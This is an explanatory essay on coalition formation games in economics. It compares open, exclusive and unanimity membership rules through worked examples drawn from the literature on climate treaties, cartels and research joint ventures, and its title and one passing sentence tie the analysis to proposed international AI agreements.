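# Open, exclusive and unanimity membership rules in coalition formation games, and what they imply for invitation-only frontier AI clubs

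## How a coalition formation game works

A coalition formation game is a mathematical model of how independent players, usually states or firms, sort themselves into groups whose members act together. Economists use these games to study pollution treaties, price cartels, customs unions and joint research by rival firms. In these settings, a group's actions also affect players outside it, and usually no authority can order a player into a group or keep it there. Economists try to work out which groups will form and last under those conditions, and how much of the possible gain from cooperation those groups will capture. To do this, they must assume a membership rule, which sets who may enter a group and whose consent a newcomer needs.

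Much of the theory was developed through the study of environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats the lack of a third party able to enforce these treaties as their essential feature. A chapter from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) explains that a state harmed by a broken agreement can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept the punishment if it loses. An agreement between states therefore lasts only while it is what economists call self-enforcing, meaning that each member does at least as well inside it as it would outside. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports that critics have the same doubt about proposed AI treaties, because they expect states to defect for an advantage in the AI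 race.

### The two stages

In the first stage of the standard game, each player chooses its membership. These choices produce a coalition structure, a division of all the players into separate groups. A player who belongs to no agreement is a singleton, and the coalition of all players is the grand coalition. In the second stage, each coalition decides how much effort its members will make, such as how many tonnes of emissions they will cut. It picks the efforts that maximise its members' joint payoff, taking the efforts of everyone outside as given. A singleton maximises its own payoff in the same way. Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008), in *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory*, describe the result as a Nash equilibrium between coalitions, in which no coalition could do better by changing its own effort while the others keep to theirs.

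Analysts solve the game backwards. They first work out the payoffs from every possible coalition structure, then ask which memberships players would choose if they foresaw those payoffs. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still presents this set-up as the typical one.

In the base model of Finus (2008), *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, all players decide simultaneously and only once, and at most one agreement can form. Other versions allow several agreements to coexist. Because players decide only once, the base model can't show how membership changes over time. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) lets membership change as the climate does, and in its numerical solution the stable coalition shrinks as temperature rises, mostly because emerging and developing regions drop out.

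Joint maximisation is also a strong assumption, and Finus calls what most of these models assume about cooperation inside a coalition "heroic". The assumption causes few problems if the players are identical, because each member then makes the same effort and gets the same payoff, so whatever is best for the coalition is best for each of them. It is harder to justify if the players differ, because the efficient plan may require the most effort from a member who gains least. The coalition may then need transfers (payments between members that redistribute the gains) to keep that member in.

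### When an agreement holds

The usual test of stability comes from work on price-fixing. d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and set the price, while the remaining firms sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders always earn more than the members, because they get the high price without restricting output. A member may still prefer to stay, because leaving weakens the cartel and lowers the price, which can leave the firm with less than it earned as a member. d’Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable cartel always exists when there are finitely many identical firms, but that no cartel is stable with a continuum of infinitesimal firms, because a single departure no longer moves the price.

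Their test has two parts. Write vᵢ(S) for the payoff of player i when coalition S forms and everybody else stands alone, as Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, do. Then S is stable if it meets both of these conditions:

- Internal stability: vᵢ(S) ≥ vᵢ(S∖{i}) for every member i. No member gains by leaving to stand alone.
- External stability: vⱼ(S) ≥ vⱼ(S∪{j}) for every outsider j. No outsider gains by joining.

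The signs are "greater than or equal to", so a player who would get the same payoff either way does not move. By contrast, FAO's chapter lets an indifferent outsider join, and Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, settle ties in favour of the larger coalition in their worked example. Ties are common in small examples with round numbers, and the tie-breaking rule can change the predicted size of an agreement by one member. If more than one coalition can form, Finus and colleagues also require that no member of one coalition gains by switching to another.

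All of these conditions consider one mover at a time. Governments can also talk to each other and move together, and strong Nash equilibrium is the concept that allows for this. It is an outcome from which no player and no group of players can move so that all who move gain. In symbols, let a be the list of everybody's announcements about membership, and uᵢ(a) the payoff to player i in the structure that follows from it. The list a is a strong Nash equilibrium if there is no group T, and no set of new announcements b for its members, such that

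uᵢ(b, a′) > uᵢ(a) for every i in T,

where a′ stands for the unchanged announcements of all players outside T. A group of one counts as a group, so every strong Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium as well. The reverse fails often, as the example below will show.

### Four players and a public good

Suppose there are four identical players. Each receives the total effort of all four, minus half the square of its own effort. If Q is total effort and qᵢ is the effort of player i, its payoff is

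Q − qᵢ²/2.

The effort is a public good. Everybody benefits from all of it, but only the player who makes it bears the cost. Ray and Vohra use this standard form for regions that control pollution, and Finus and Rundshagen (2005), in *Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, use it for countries that cut emissions.

Each member of a coalition of size k supplies k units of effort. One more unit of effort gives one unit of benefit to each of the k members, so it is worth k to the coalition. At effort q, a small increase costs q per unit, so the coalition has each member raise its effort until q = k. A singleton therefore supplies 1, each member of a pair supplies 2, and a coalition of size k supplies k² in total. Q is the sum of these squares over all coalitions, and each member of a coalition of size k receives Q − k²/2.

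Four named players can divide into groups in fifteen ways. Because the players are identical, only group sizes matter, which leaves five structures. In (3,1), for example, the trio supplies 9 in total and the singleton supplies 1, so Q is 10. Each trio member's payoff is 10 minus 4.5 for its effort, or 5.5, while the singleton's is 10 minus 0.5, or 9.5.

| Coalition structure | Total effort | Payoff to each coalition member | Payoff to each singleton | Sum of payoffs |
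|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | 4 | – | 3.5 | 14 |
| (2,1,1) | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 19 |
| (2,2) | 8 | 6 | – | 24 |
| (3,1) | 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 26 |
| (4) | 16 | 8 | – | 32 |

Every number follows from the payoff formula, and Finus and Rundshagen already give the same payoffs for the same four countries. The structure (2,2) can arise only where the rules permit more than one agreement.

Full cooperation produces four times the effort of no cooperation and more than twice the payoff. Partial cooperation also helps, and it helps outsiders most. When two players form a pair, the payoff to each of the other two rises from 3.5 to 5.5 without their doing anything more. When a third player joins the pair, the remaining outsider's payoff rises from 5.5 to 9.5. This is a positive externality, meaning that outsiders gain when others form or enlarge a coalition. Eyckmans and Finus's definition requires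 that, for any coalition S and any member i, i's entry leaves no outsider j worse off, so vⱼ(S) ≥ vⱼ(S∖{i}), and makes at least one outsider strictly better off.

The externality is negative if the inequality is reversed, meaning that outsiders lose when others form or enlarge a coalition. A customs union is the usual example. Its members drop the tariffs between them and set a common tariff on everyone else, so each new entrant can worsen the terms of trade of the countries still outside. Eyckmans and Finus describe a game as having positive or negative externalities only if the effect has the same sign for every coalition that could form.

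With a positive externality, the gain to outsiders gives players a reason to stay out of a coalition or leave it. Suppose one member of the grand coalition, who receives 8, leaves while the other three stay together. Its own effort drops from 4 to 1, which saves it 7.5 in cost. The remaining three drop from 4 to 3 each, because each unit of their effort now benefits one fewer member. Total effort falls from 16 to 10, so the leaver loses 6 in benefit. Its payoff rises by 1.5 to 9.5, while the payoff of each remaining member falls to 5.5. The grand coalition is therefore not internally stable. The leaver's gain depends on the other three staying together, and whether they do depends partly on the membership rule.

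The others could easily pay one player to stay, but no system of transfers can give all four enough to stay. Each could get 9.5 by being the only one to leave, which adds up to 38, while the grand coalition has only 32 to share. Eyckmans and Finus base their analysis on this comparison, checking whether each coalition's total payoff covers the sum of what its members could each get by leaving. Free-riding persists even though each merger in the table raises the combined payoff of the players who take part in it (the trio and the singleton go from 26 to 32), a property economists call superadditivity.

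The table also shows the difference between the two kinds of equilibrium. If all four players announce that they will stay out, each receives 3.5. Finus points out that everyone staying out is always a Nash equilibrium, because a player who alone announces that it wants to join has nobody to join. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because all four can change their announcements together, form the grand coalition and receive 8 each.

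The FAO chapter writes the payoff more generally as wQ − cq²/2, where w is the value of a unit of effort to each country and c sets its cost. Using this formula multiplies every payoff by w²/c and changes nothing else. With the chapter's values, w = 10 and c = 0.25, the multiplier is 400. Raising w or lowering c therefore makes cooperation worth more but doesn't change any player's preference between joining and staying out. The shape of the benefit matters more. Here each further unit of effort is worth as much as the last, so no coalition's best effort depends on what the others do. If each further unit is instead worth less than the last, outsiders cut their own effort as a coalition expands and undo some of its work. Finus and Rundshagen show that outsiders still gain from a merger in that case, and that members of smaller coalitions still do better than members of larger ones.

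### The assumption that members comply

A state can free-ride on an agreement by staying out, or by joining and then not doing what it promised. Models of membership deal only with staying out. As Finus notes, they assume, often implicitly, that a state that joins will comply. Ray and Vohra make this assumption explicit. In their model, signing a binding agreement solves the free-rider problem among the signatories.

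The results depend on the assumption that members keep their promises. Suppose a member of the grand coalition stays in but secretly supplies 1 instead of the 4 it promised. Total effort is then 13 and the cheat receives 12.5. That is more than the 8 it gets by keeping its promise or the 9.5 it would get by leaving openly, because the other three believe it is cooperating and still supply 4 each. If all four members reason this way, each ends up back at 3.5. A separate class of models takes a coalition as given and is used to study whether credible threats can hold its members to their obligations. Finus surveyed the field in 2008 and found that it still needed models that capture both kinds of free-riding, staying outside a coalition and cheating inside it. A result about which coalitions are stable therefore applies to agreements whose members can check on one another well enough that none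 gains by cheating.

### Who decides on entry

The two stages leave open who decides whether a player gets in, which could be the player itself, the existing members, or everyone named in the agreement. The external stability condition of d'Aspremont and colleagues is itself a membership rule, because it assumes that an outsider who would gain by joining can do so without the members' consent. That was a natural way to model firms that follow a price. Finus and colleagues change the condition so that members vote on each applicant, and *Stable Coalitions*, by Carraro and Marchiori, examines how open and exclusive membership, among other assumptions, affect the size of coalitions. The payoffs in the table are the same under every rule, but the rule determines which moves between rows a player can make without anyone's consent, and therefore which rows can last.

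## Open membership: anyone may join

Open membership is the rule under which any player may join any coalition without its members' permission. In *The Two-Stage Game Approach to Coalition Formation*, Hagen, von Mouche and Weikard (2020) treat a membership rule as a way of turning players' announcements into a coalition structure, so defining a rule means stating what players may announce and which coalitions result. Economists have defined open membership in two ways, one for a single agreement and one for several at once. The two definitions give different results even for the four players in the earlier example.

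### One agreement: in or out

In the game that d'Aspremont and his co-authors used to model price cartels, a player can announce only "in" or "out". Everyone who announces "in" belongs to the agreement, and everyone else is a singleton. An outsider can join just by changing its announcement.

Let M(k) and O(k) be the payoffs to a member and an outsider when an agreement has k members. Ansink and Withagen show in *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* (2016) that, for identical players, internal stability becomes M(k) ≥ O(k−1) and external stability O(k) ≥ M(k+1).

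Suppose there are n players, each with the payoff from the four-player example (total effort minus half the square of the player's own effort). The largest stable agreement follows in five steps.

1. The k members supply k units each, or k² in total, and the n − k outsiders supply 1 each. Total effort is k² + n − k.
2. A member's payoff is therefore M(k) = k² + n − k − k²/2 = k²/2 + n − k.
3. If one member leaves, k − 1 members remain and total effort becomes (k−1)² + n − k + 1. The leaver supplies 1 unit, which costs it ½, so O(k−1) = k² − 3k + n + 3/2.
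4. The member stays if k²/2 + n − k ≥ k² − 3k + n + 3/2. The n on each side cancels, and the condition becomes k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0.
5. This factors into (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only for k between 1 and 3.

An agreement can thus have at most three members, however many players there are. A member that leaves an agreement of size k reduces total effort by 2k − 2 and saves (k² − 1)/2 in cost. The loss grows linearly with k, but the saving grows with k². In a pair, a member would lose 2 and save 1.5 by leaving, so it stays. In a trio, the loss and the saving are both 4. In an agreement of ten, a member would lose 18 and save 49.5 by leaving.

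The limit matters more as the number of players rises. With a hundred players, total effort is 100 without any agreement, 106 if three cooperate and 10,000 if everyone does. Each player would receive 5,000 under full cooperation, but with a three-player coalition, members receive 101.5 each and outsiders 105.5. The limit of three depends on this payoff form, and Karp and Simon (2012) identify conditions under which the stable coalition can be large even when the gains from cooperation are large.

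An outsider that joins a pair gets the same payoff as before, so if indifferent players don't move, both the pair and the trio are stable. With four players, however, only the trio is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group can gain by moving together. If a pair has formed, the two outsiders can both announce "in" and raise their payoffs from 5.5 to 8. If a trio has formed, the lone outsider already gets 9.5, the highest payoff available to anyone, and no group of members gains by leaving.

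### Why open entry became the standard assumption

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) applied the in-or-out game to environmental treaties. Ansink and Withagen still treat open membership as part of the standard model.

The assumption of open membership matched the treaties that economists wanted to explain. According to Finus, almost every international environmental treaty applies open membership. The assumption also suited the good that these treaties supply, because a more stable climate is a public good and a newcomer's entry takes nothing from existing members.

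In the single-agreement example, each member's payoff rises with every newcomer, from 4 in a pair to 8 in the grand coalition. Members would therefore admit every applicant even if they could refuse, so assuming open entry changes nothing. The problem is that too few players apply. Members' willingness to admit everyone depends on the players being identical, because a newcomer with different interests can leave some members worse off.

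Because too few countries are willing to join, some economists have looked for ways to pay more of them to do so. Carraro and Siniscalco considered having some outsiders pay the coalition so that other outsiders will enter it. Ansink and Withagen later developed this idea and called the paying outsiders supporters. In their model, a supporter pays only if the money enlarges the coalition and leaves the supporter better off than it would be with the largest coalition that is stable without support. They found that such supporters exist in equilibrium under mild conditions on costs and benefits, and that original members, new members, supporters and remaining free-riders all gain.

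Ansink and Withagen acknowledge that their result relies on the usual assumption of compliance, which they extend to countries that take the payment and join. They also knew of no environmental agreement that had received money from countries outside it, so payment for entry was still a theoretical remedy when they wrote.

### Several agreements: announcing a label

In *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, Yi (1998) describes a game from his work with Hyukseung Shin in which several coalitions can exist at once. Each of N firms announces one of N "addresses". Firms that announce the same address form a coalition, and a firm whose address nobody else announces is a singleton. A firm can join any coalition by switching to that coalition's address, and the members cannot stop it.

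A player in this game can leave a coalition to stand alone, move directly to another coalition, or join another singleton to form a pair. The table below lists every kind of single move in the four-player example, with the payoffs from the earlier table.

| Starting structure | Move by one player | New structure | Mover's payoff | Does the mover gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | A singleton joins another singleton | (2,1,1) | 3.5 → 4 | Yes |
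| (2,1,1) | A singleton joins the other singleton | (2,2) | 5.5 → 6 | Yes |
| (2,1,1) | A singleton joins the pair | (3,1) | 5.5 → 5.5 | No |
| (2,1,1) | A pair member stands alone | (1,1,1,1) | 4 → 3.5 | No |
| (2,1,1) | A pair member joins a singleton | (2,1,1) | 4 → 4 | No |
| (2,2) | A pair member stands alone | (2,1,1) | 6 → 5.5 | No |
| (2,2) | A pair member joins the other pair | (3,1) | 6 → 5.5 | No |
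| (3,1) | A trio member joins the singleton | (2,2) | 5.5 → 6 | Yes |
| (3,1) | A trio member stands alone | (2,1,1) | 5.5 → 5.5 | No |
| (3,1) | The singleton joins the trio | (4) | 9.5 → 8 | No |
| (4) | A member stands alone | (3,1) | 8 → 9.5 | Yes |

Only in (2,2) does no player have a profitable move, so it is the only stable structure. Everyone standing alone was an equilibrium in the in-or-out game, but it isn't one here because any player can gain 0.5 by joining another.

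The trio, which was stable as a single agreement, is unstable under open membership because a member can gain by leaving to join the lone outsider. A member that leaves to stand alone gains nothing. If it instead chooses the outsider's label, its effort falls from 3 to 2, which raises its payoff by 2.5. Total effort falls from 10 to 8, which lowers its payoff by 2, for a net gain of 0.5. The outsider's payoff drops from 9.5 to 6, because it now belongs to a pair and must double its own effort. It would prefer to refuse the newcomer, but open membership doesn't allow that.

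The two pairs together supply 8 units of effort, compared with 10 under a single trio and 6 under a single pair, so whether allowing a second agreement helps depends on which of these would have formed without it. Under open membership with several agreements, this example has no strong Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which no player or group can gain by moving. All four players could do better than (2,2) by announcing a common label and receiving 8 each, and in every other structure some player gains by moving alone.

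With more players, a second agreement is clearly useful. Suppose a player leaves a coalition of size a for a group that had b members, where b = 0 means standing alone. Its gain is

½(b + 1 − a)(3 − a − b),

whatever the other coalitions look like. No coalition of more than three survives, because a member would gain by standing alone. Two singletons can't last beside each other, and neither can a singleton beside a trio. The stable structures therefore consist of pairs and trios, or of pairs and one singleton. With a hundred players they produce between 200 and 296 units of effort, which is well above the 106 from a single trio and still under 3 per cent of the 10,000 from full cooperation. Small groups multiply, but no group grows.

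Free-riding has a similar effect on firms that do research together. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998) models firms that benefit strongly from research done by others. In this model, a coalition of the whole industry would be best for society, but open membership rarely sustains it.

### Restricted open membership

Membership rules can fall between free entry and a vote on each applicant. In *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Finus and Rundshagen (2003) compared six rules, including open membership and "restricted open membership". The restriction isn't clear from the name alone. One version, which bears directly on the failure of the trio, keeps every existing coalition open to all but lets a player declare that it will stay alone and that no one may join it.

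Under that version, a member of the trio can no longer join the outsider. It can only stand alone, which leaves its payoff at 5.5, so (3,1) becomes stable. The restriction also keeps less productive structures stable. If all four players declare that they stand alone, no single player can start a pair, and if two players do so beside a pair, neither can join the other. Every structure except the grand coalition therefore survives moves by one player, but only (3,1) also survives moves by groups. In the others, two players who have declared that they stand alone can withdraw their declarations together and form a pair, or the members of (2,2) can all move to the grand coalition.

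This small change in the entry rule raises the example's stable effort from 8 to 10 by protecting the free-rider, even though coalitions of two or more still cannot refuse new members.

### Unequal players

Assuming that players are identical makes these games easy to solve, but it can also hide instability. Belleflamme's *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (1998) models firms that form associations to reduce their production costs and then compete in the same market. If the firms are identical, open entry leads all of them to join one association, as Yi also proved for his joint ventures. Belleflamme showed that this result fails once the firms differ in how much they benefit from membership.

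In his model, the unit cost of firm i falls by μᵢ for every member of its association, itself included. A firm with a high μᵢ therefore benefits more from a large association. Take four firms, numbered from the lowest μ to the highest. Belleflamme found three possibilities:

- If 12μ₁ ≥ μ₂ + μ₃ + μ₄, all four firms form one association.
- If that condition fails but μ₁ + 4μ₂ ≥ μ₃ + μ₄, firm 1 stands alone and the other three form an association.
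- If both conditions fail, no structure is stable.

Firm 1 is the most likely to leave because it benefits least from partnering with the others. Leaving hurts it by raising its own costs but helps it by raising the costs of its three former partners, who are also its competitors. The first condition compares these two effects.

With benefits of 1, 3, 5 and 6, firm 1 leaves and the remaining three stay together. If the second firm's benefit is 2 instead of 3, no grouping of the firms is stable. Belleflamme's formula for the gain from a move then produces a cycle in which each firm gains by its own move. Firm 1 leaves the association of all four, and firm 2 leaves firms 3 and 4 to join it. Firm 4 then joins firms 1 and 2, and firm 3, now alone, follows. All four are together again, and firm 1 again gains by leaving. Firms 1 and 2 lose when firm 3 arrives, but under open membership they have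 to let it in.

This cycle comes from a model of competing firms, so it doesn't show that the membership of an open treaty would never settle. But it does show that when open entry produces a stable structure among identical players, the same structure may not be stable among unequal ones, and there may be no stable structure at all.

Belleflamme recovered a stable outcome by allowing at most two associations and giving each firm its own degree of preference between them. As a real example, he cites work by Axelrod and colleagues on nine computer companies that chose in 1988 between two groups sponsoring rival versions of the Unix operating system. His model always has at least one coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, meaning a structure in which no firm gains by moving alone and no group gains by a joint move that would itself last. When two associations form, every member of an association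 prefers it more strongly than any outside firm does. If the firms' preferences are far enough apart, a single association of all firms cannot be an equilibrium.

A strong Nash equilibrium may still not exist. In Belleflamme's example with five firms, all five can settle in either association, but from each of these outcomes two firms can move together and both gain. The existence result also requires fixing the maximum number of associations in advance, even though a theory of coalition formation ought to explain that number. Belleflamme calls this the main drawback of the model.

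## Exclusive membership: current members may refuse an applicant

Under exclusive membership, a player may join a coalition only if its current members consent. Two of Belleflamme's firms lost when a third joined them under open membership, and the lone outsider in the four-player example lost 3.5 when a member of the trio joined it. The two firms and the outsider could have refused under exclusive membership. The rule affects only entry, so members still can't expel anyone or stop anyone from leaving.

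### Voting on an applicant

Eyckmans and Finus (2003), in *New Roads to International Environmental Agreements*, define two versions of the rule. Suppose that an outsider j would gain by joining coalition S, so that vⱼ(S∪{j}) > vⱼ(S). Under open membership, j simply enters. Under exclusive membership, the members vote:

- Majority accession: S refuses j if at least half of its members would lose, meaning that vᵢ(S∪{j}) < vᵢ(S) for at least half of the members i.
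- Unanimous accession: S refuses j if vᵢ(S∪{j}) < vᵢ(S) for even one member i.

A member whose payoff would stay the same doesn't object. In a coalition of two, one objection is half the vote, so it keeps an applicant out under both unanimous and majority accession. In a coalition of three, one objection is enough under unanimous accession, but two are needed under majority accession. Eyckmans and Finus assume complete information, so each member knows before the vote how the applicant's entry would change its payoff.

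If several coalitions can exist, an applicant may already belong to one of them. It needs the consent of the coalition it wants to join, but not of the one it wants to leave. A player that wants to form a pair with a singleton needs that singleton's consent.

### Announcing a list: the Delta game

An older model of exclusive membership has no vote. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, built a theory of how coalitions form and last, based on how much each player values its place in a given coalition structure. Later economists took the Delta game from their work, and Eyckmans and Finus (2003) use it as their exclusive membership rule in *Coalition Formation in a Global Warming Game*. Each player announces a list of the players it wants in its coalition, including itself. Players who announce identical lists form a coalition, and everyone else remains alone.

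Eyckmans and Finus give an example with six players. Players 1 and 2 announce {1,2,3}, and player 3 announces {3}. Player 4 announces {4,5,6}, while players 5 and 6 announce {5,6}. This produces the pairs {1,2} and {5,6} and leaves players 3 and 4 as singletons. Player 3 chose to be alone, but player 4 is alone because players 5 and 6 left it off their lists.

Under exclusive membership, when one player leaves a coalition, the remaining members stay together. For example, if players 1, 2 and 3 all announce the list {1,2,3} and player 3 then switches to {3}, players 1 and 2 still form a pair because their lists match, even though both lists name player 3. This makes leaving attractive when outsiders benefit from a coalition's work, because the remaining members continue that work. Under unanimous formation, one exit dissolves the coalition.

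In the Delta game, the members of a coalition can also exclude any outsider by listing only each other. An outsider can't match their list, because its own list must include itself. A single player can then change the structure only by leaving its coalition to stand alone, so any structure in which no player gains by doing this is a Nash equilibrium.

In the four-player example, every structure except the grand coalition meets that condition, including the one in which all four players stand alone. Any two of them could raise their payoffs from 3.5 to 4 by forming a pair, but neither can do so by changing only its own list. A pair can form under accession voting, because a lone player that would gain from a partner consents when another asks to join it. The table compares the rules when several agreements may coexist and players move one at a time.

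| Rule | Stable structures | Total effort in each |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | (2,2) | 8 |
| Majority or unanimous accession | (2,2), (3,1) | 8, 10 |
| Delta game | (1,1,1,1), (2,1,1), (2,2), (3,1) | 4, 6, 8, 10 |

In the Delta game, only (3,1) is also stable when groups can move together. In each of the other three structures, the members of some group could all gain by changing their lists together.

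### More stable structures, by definition

The table is an example of a general result. Eyckmans and Finus show that every structure stable under open membership is also stable under majority accession, and that every structure stable under majority accession is also stable under unanimous accession.

In a structure that is stable under open membership, no member gains by leaving and no player gains by joining another coalition. Nobody applies, so the structure is also stable when members vote on applicants. In a structure that is stable under majority accession, some players may want to join a coalition, but each of them would hurt at least half of its members. Under unanimous accession, at least one member would therefore refuse each applicant, so the structure is stable under that rule too.

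The relation holds when only one agreement can exist and when several can, but not across the two settings. A lone pair among the four players is stable if only one agreement can exist. If a second agreement is possible, the lone pair is unstable under every accession rule, because the two outsiders then form their own pair.

In *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, Finus and Rundshagen (2009) compared six membership rules for games in which outsiders gain from cooperation. They found that agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive than under open membership, and easier still when forming a coalition requires more consensus. Their 2003 comparison allowed countries to differ in any way, and four of the six rules were forms of exclusive membership that differed in the degree of unanimity required.

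A rule that blocks more moves preserves more structures, whether they are good or bad, so greater stability isn't in itself a point in its favour. In the four-player example, the Delta game adds a structure with a total effort of 10 to those that are stable under open membership, but it also adds one with a total effort of 4. Eyckmans and Finus note that determining from theory whether the added structures are better requires very restrictive assumptions, including identical players, payoffs that don't change over time, and efforts that don't respond to the efforts of others.

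They therefore turned to a climate model. In the version with transfers, 34 structures were stable in the Delta game, but for 19 of these, another stable structure made at least one region better off and none worse off. In a different climate model, *The Effect of Membership Rules and Voting Schemes* reports better outcomes under exclusive than under open membership. Whether refusing applicants improves outcomes depends on which moves it blocks.

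### A free-rider that refuses company

Under open membership, the structure (3,1) is unstable because a member of the trio gains by joining the lone outsider. Under exclusive membership, the outsider refuses that member, who stays in the trio because it gains nothing by standing alone. This makes (3,1) stable, and total effort can reach 10 instead of 8.

The other three players would all prefer the move, which would raise each one's payoff from 5.5 to 6. The two members left behind would gain because each could reduce its effort from 3 to 2. The outsider refuses because the move would reduce its own payoff by 3.5. Its only motive is to go on free-riding, but its refusal keeps the combined payoff at 26 instead of 24.

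The outsider's right to remain alone is enough here, without any coalition of two or more having to refuse anyone. Players already have that right under the version of restricted open membership that lets them declare they will stand alone. In *New Roads*, Eyckmans and Finus even include it in their definition of open membership for several agreements. Anyone comparing "open" and "exclusive" results from different papers therefore has to check which of the two rules includes this right.

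A formula shows when a group would refuse an applicant. Suppose that a player leaves a coalition of a members and applies to a group of b members, where b is at least 1. Its move changes total effort by 2(b + 1 − a), and it raises the cost of effort for each receiving member by b + ½. The payoff of each receiving member therefore changes by

2(b + 1 − a) − (b + ½) = b + 3/2 − 2a.

With a = 3 and b = 1, the outsider loses 3.5. Small groups do not want applicants from large coalitions, because the move lowers effort in the old coalition by more than it raises effort in the new one.

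Refusal achieves little when there are many players. Coalitions of more than three still break up, and two singletons still agree to form a pair. Among coalitions of three or fewer, refusal blocks only one profitable move, in which a member of a trio leaves to join a singleton. Exclusive membership therefore adds only stable structures with a single free-rider and one or more trios. With a hundred players, the best of these has 33 trios and one singleton. The players then supply 298 units of effort in total, only two more than in the best structure under open membership.

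The effect is in the same direction when competing firms do research. Yi and Hyukseung Shin (2000) found that when much of the benefit of research spills over to other firms, exclusive membership supports more concentrated coalitions than open membership does, and the industry then invests more in research. A (3,1) structure, for example, is more concentrated than (2,2).

Like open membership, however, exclusive membership rarely sustains a coalition of the whole industry. As the four-player example shows, the entry rule helps little once everyone belongs, because there is no outsider to refuse and no other coalition to join. A member that wants to leave can only stand alone, which both rules permit. Yi and Shin conclude that governments could encourage more firms to take part by subsidising consortia for basic research with high spillovers.

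### When members have no reason to refuse

With identical players and a single agreement, members never refuse an applicant, because every newcomer raises their payoffs. Each applicant starts out alone, so a = 1 in the formula above, and each member of an agreement of size b gains b − ½. Open and exclusive membership therefore produce the same stable agreements.

The limit of three members remains as well, because exclusive membership doesn't reduce what a member gains by leaving a larger agreement.

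This result covers a large share of the literature on treaties. In *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori say that work on environmental coalitions standardly assumes a member's payoff rises steadily with the number of members. The right to refuse an applicant matters only if a newcomer could hurt current members, which can happen if players differ or if members share a benefit that becomes crowded.

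### An entrant that would drive others out

Finus explains that when states are unequal, refusing an applicant helps keep existing members from leaving. In his climate model, a country such as China can cut emissions cheaply but gains little from lower emissions, so the efficient plan for any coalition that includes it requires large cuts from China that mostly benefit others. The European Union's cuts are expensive, but it gains a lot from lower emissions. Without transfers, countries in the Union's position want to join coalitions whose members would be worse off with them inside and might then leave.

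Suppose countries A and B each value a unit of total effort at 1, and country C values it at 3. Each country's cost of effort is half the square of its effort. As before, a coalition raises each member's effort until the last unit costs as much as it is worth to all the members combined. A pact between A and B requires 2 units from each, because a unit is worth 1 + 1 to them. If C joins, a unit is worth 5 to the coalition, so each of the three must supply 5.

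| Agreement | Total effort | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Payoff to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| A and B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| B and C | 9 | 8.5 | 1 | 19 | 28.5 |
| A, B and C | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 32.5 | 37.5 |

Suppose only one agreement can form. A and B both gain from their agreement, and neither wants to leave it. Under open membership, C joins because its payoff nearly doubles. A's payoff falls to 2.5, so A leaves and gets 8.5. B then receives only 1 in the remaining agreement with C, so B also leaves and no agreement remains.

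Under exclusive membership, A and B both vote against C, and their pact survives. Total effort is 7 instead of 5, and all three countries do better than they would without an agreement. Even C gains from being refused, because its payoff is 16.5 instead of the 10.5 it would get if the coalition broke up.

Payments would work much better than refusal in this case. C gains 16 by entering the pact, while A and B together lose 5. If C paid each of them 6.5, A and B would end up with 9 each, more than the 8.5 either could get by leaving. C would keep 19.5, more than it would get outside. The coalition of all three would then be stable under any entry rule, with a total effort of 15. Refusal is useful here because the countries cannot make these payments. Finus gives his explanation for the case without transfers.

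The choice between majority and unanimous accession matters once a coalition has three or more members. An applicant may benefit most members but hurt one. Under majority voting, that applicant gets in, and the member it hurts may then leave. Finus points out that unanimity makes it easier to keep such applicants out. But unanimity also lets a member that would lose only slightly, and would stay anyway, block an applicant whose entry would do the group far more good than harm.

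### Crowding of a shared benefit

Economists call a benefit excludable if a coalition can keep it from outsiders. Excludability is separate from exclusive membership, which concerns who decides on entry, but it affects how often members have to make that decision. Outsiders have more reason to apply when they can get a benefit only by joining than when the coalition provides a public good, much of which they get anyway.

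Carraro and Marchiori measure excludability on a scale from 0, where outsiders receive the benefit as a public good, to 1, where outsiders receive nothing. In their example, a joint research agreement lowers its members' production costs, which lets them take market share from firms outside. This gain shrinks as more firms join and disappears when all of them are members. Each member's payoff therefore rises at first, then falls after the agreement passes a certain size.

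Their analysis assumes open membership, and they note that exclusive membership could lead to different results. Under open membership, everyone joins if outsiders can be excluded from enough of the benefit, even though the last entrants lower the payoff of earlier members. If too much of the benefit reaches outsiders, only some players join.

With exclusive membership, an agreement that grows one member at a time stops near the size at which each member's payoff peaks. Suppose there are six players, and a club of c members, with c at least 2, gives each member c(8 − c) and outsiders nothing. Each member receives 16 in a club of four and 15 in a club of five, so the four members refuse a fifth. Their total payoff is 64, whereas under open membership all six players join and receive 12 each, for a total of 72.

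The comparison changes if crowding is slightly worse. If each member receives c(7 − c), the club again stops at four, and each member receives 12, for a total of 48. Under open membership, all six join and receive 6 each, for a total of 36. In both cases, refusal protects the members and leaves two players with nothing, but it raises the combined payoff of all six players only when crowding is worse.

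A club that already has too many members can't use the rule to shrink. With either formula, clubs of five and six are also stable under exclusive membership, because every member prefers staying to receiving nothing and the others can't expel it. Founders can therefore keep the club at four members if they start with four, but they can't get back to four if they begin by inviting everyone.

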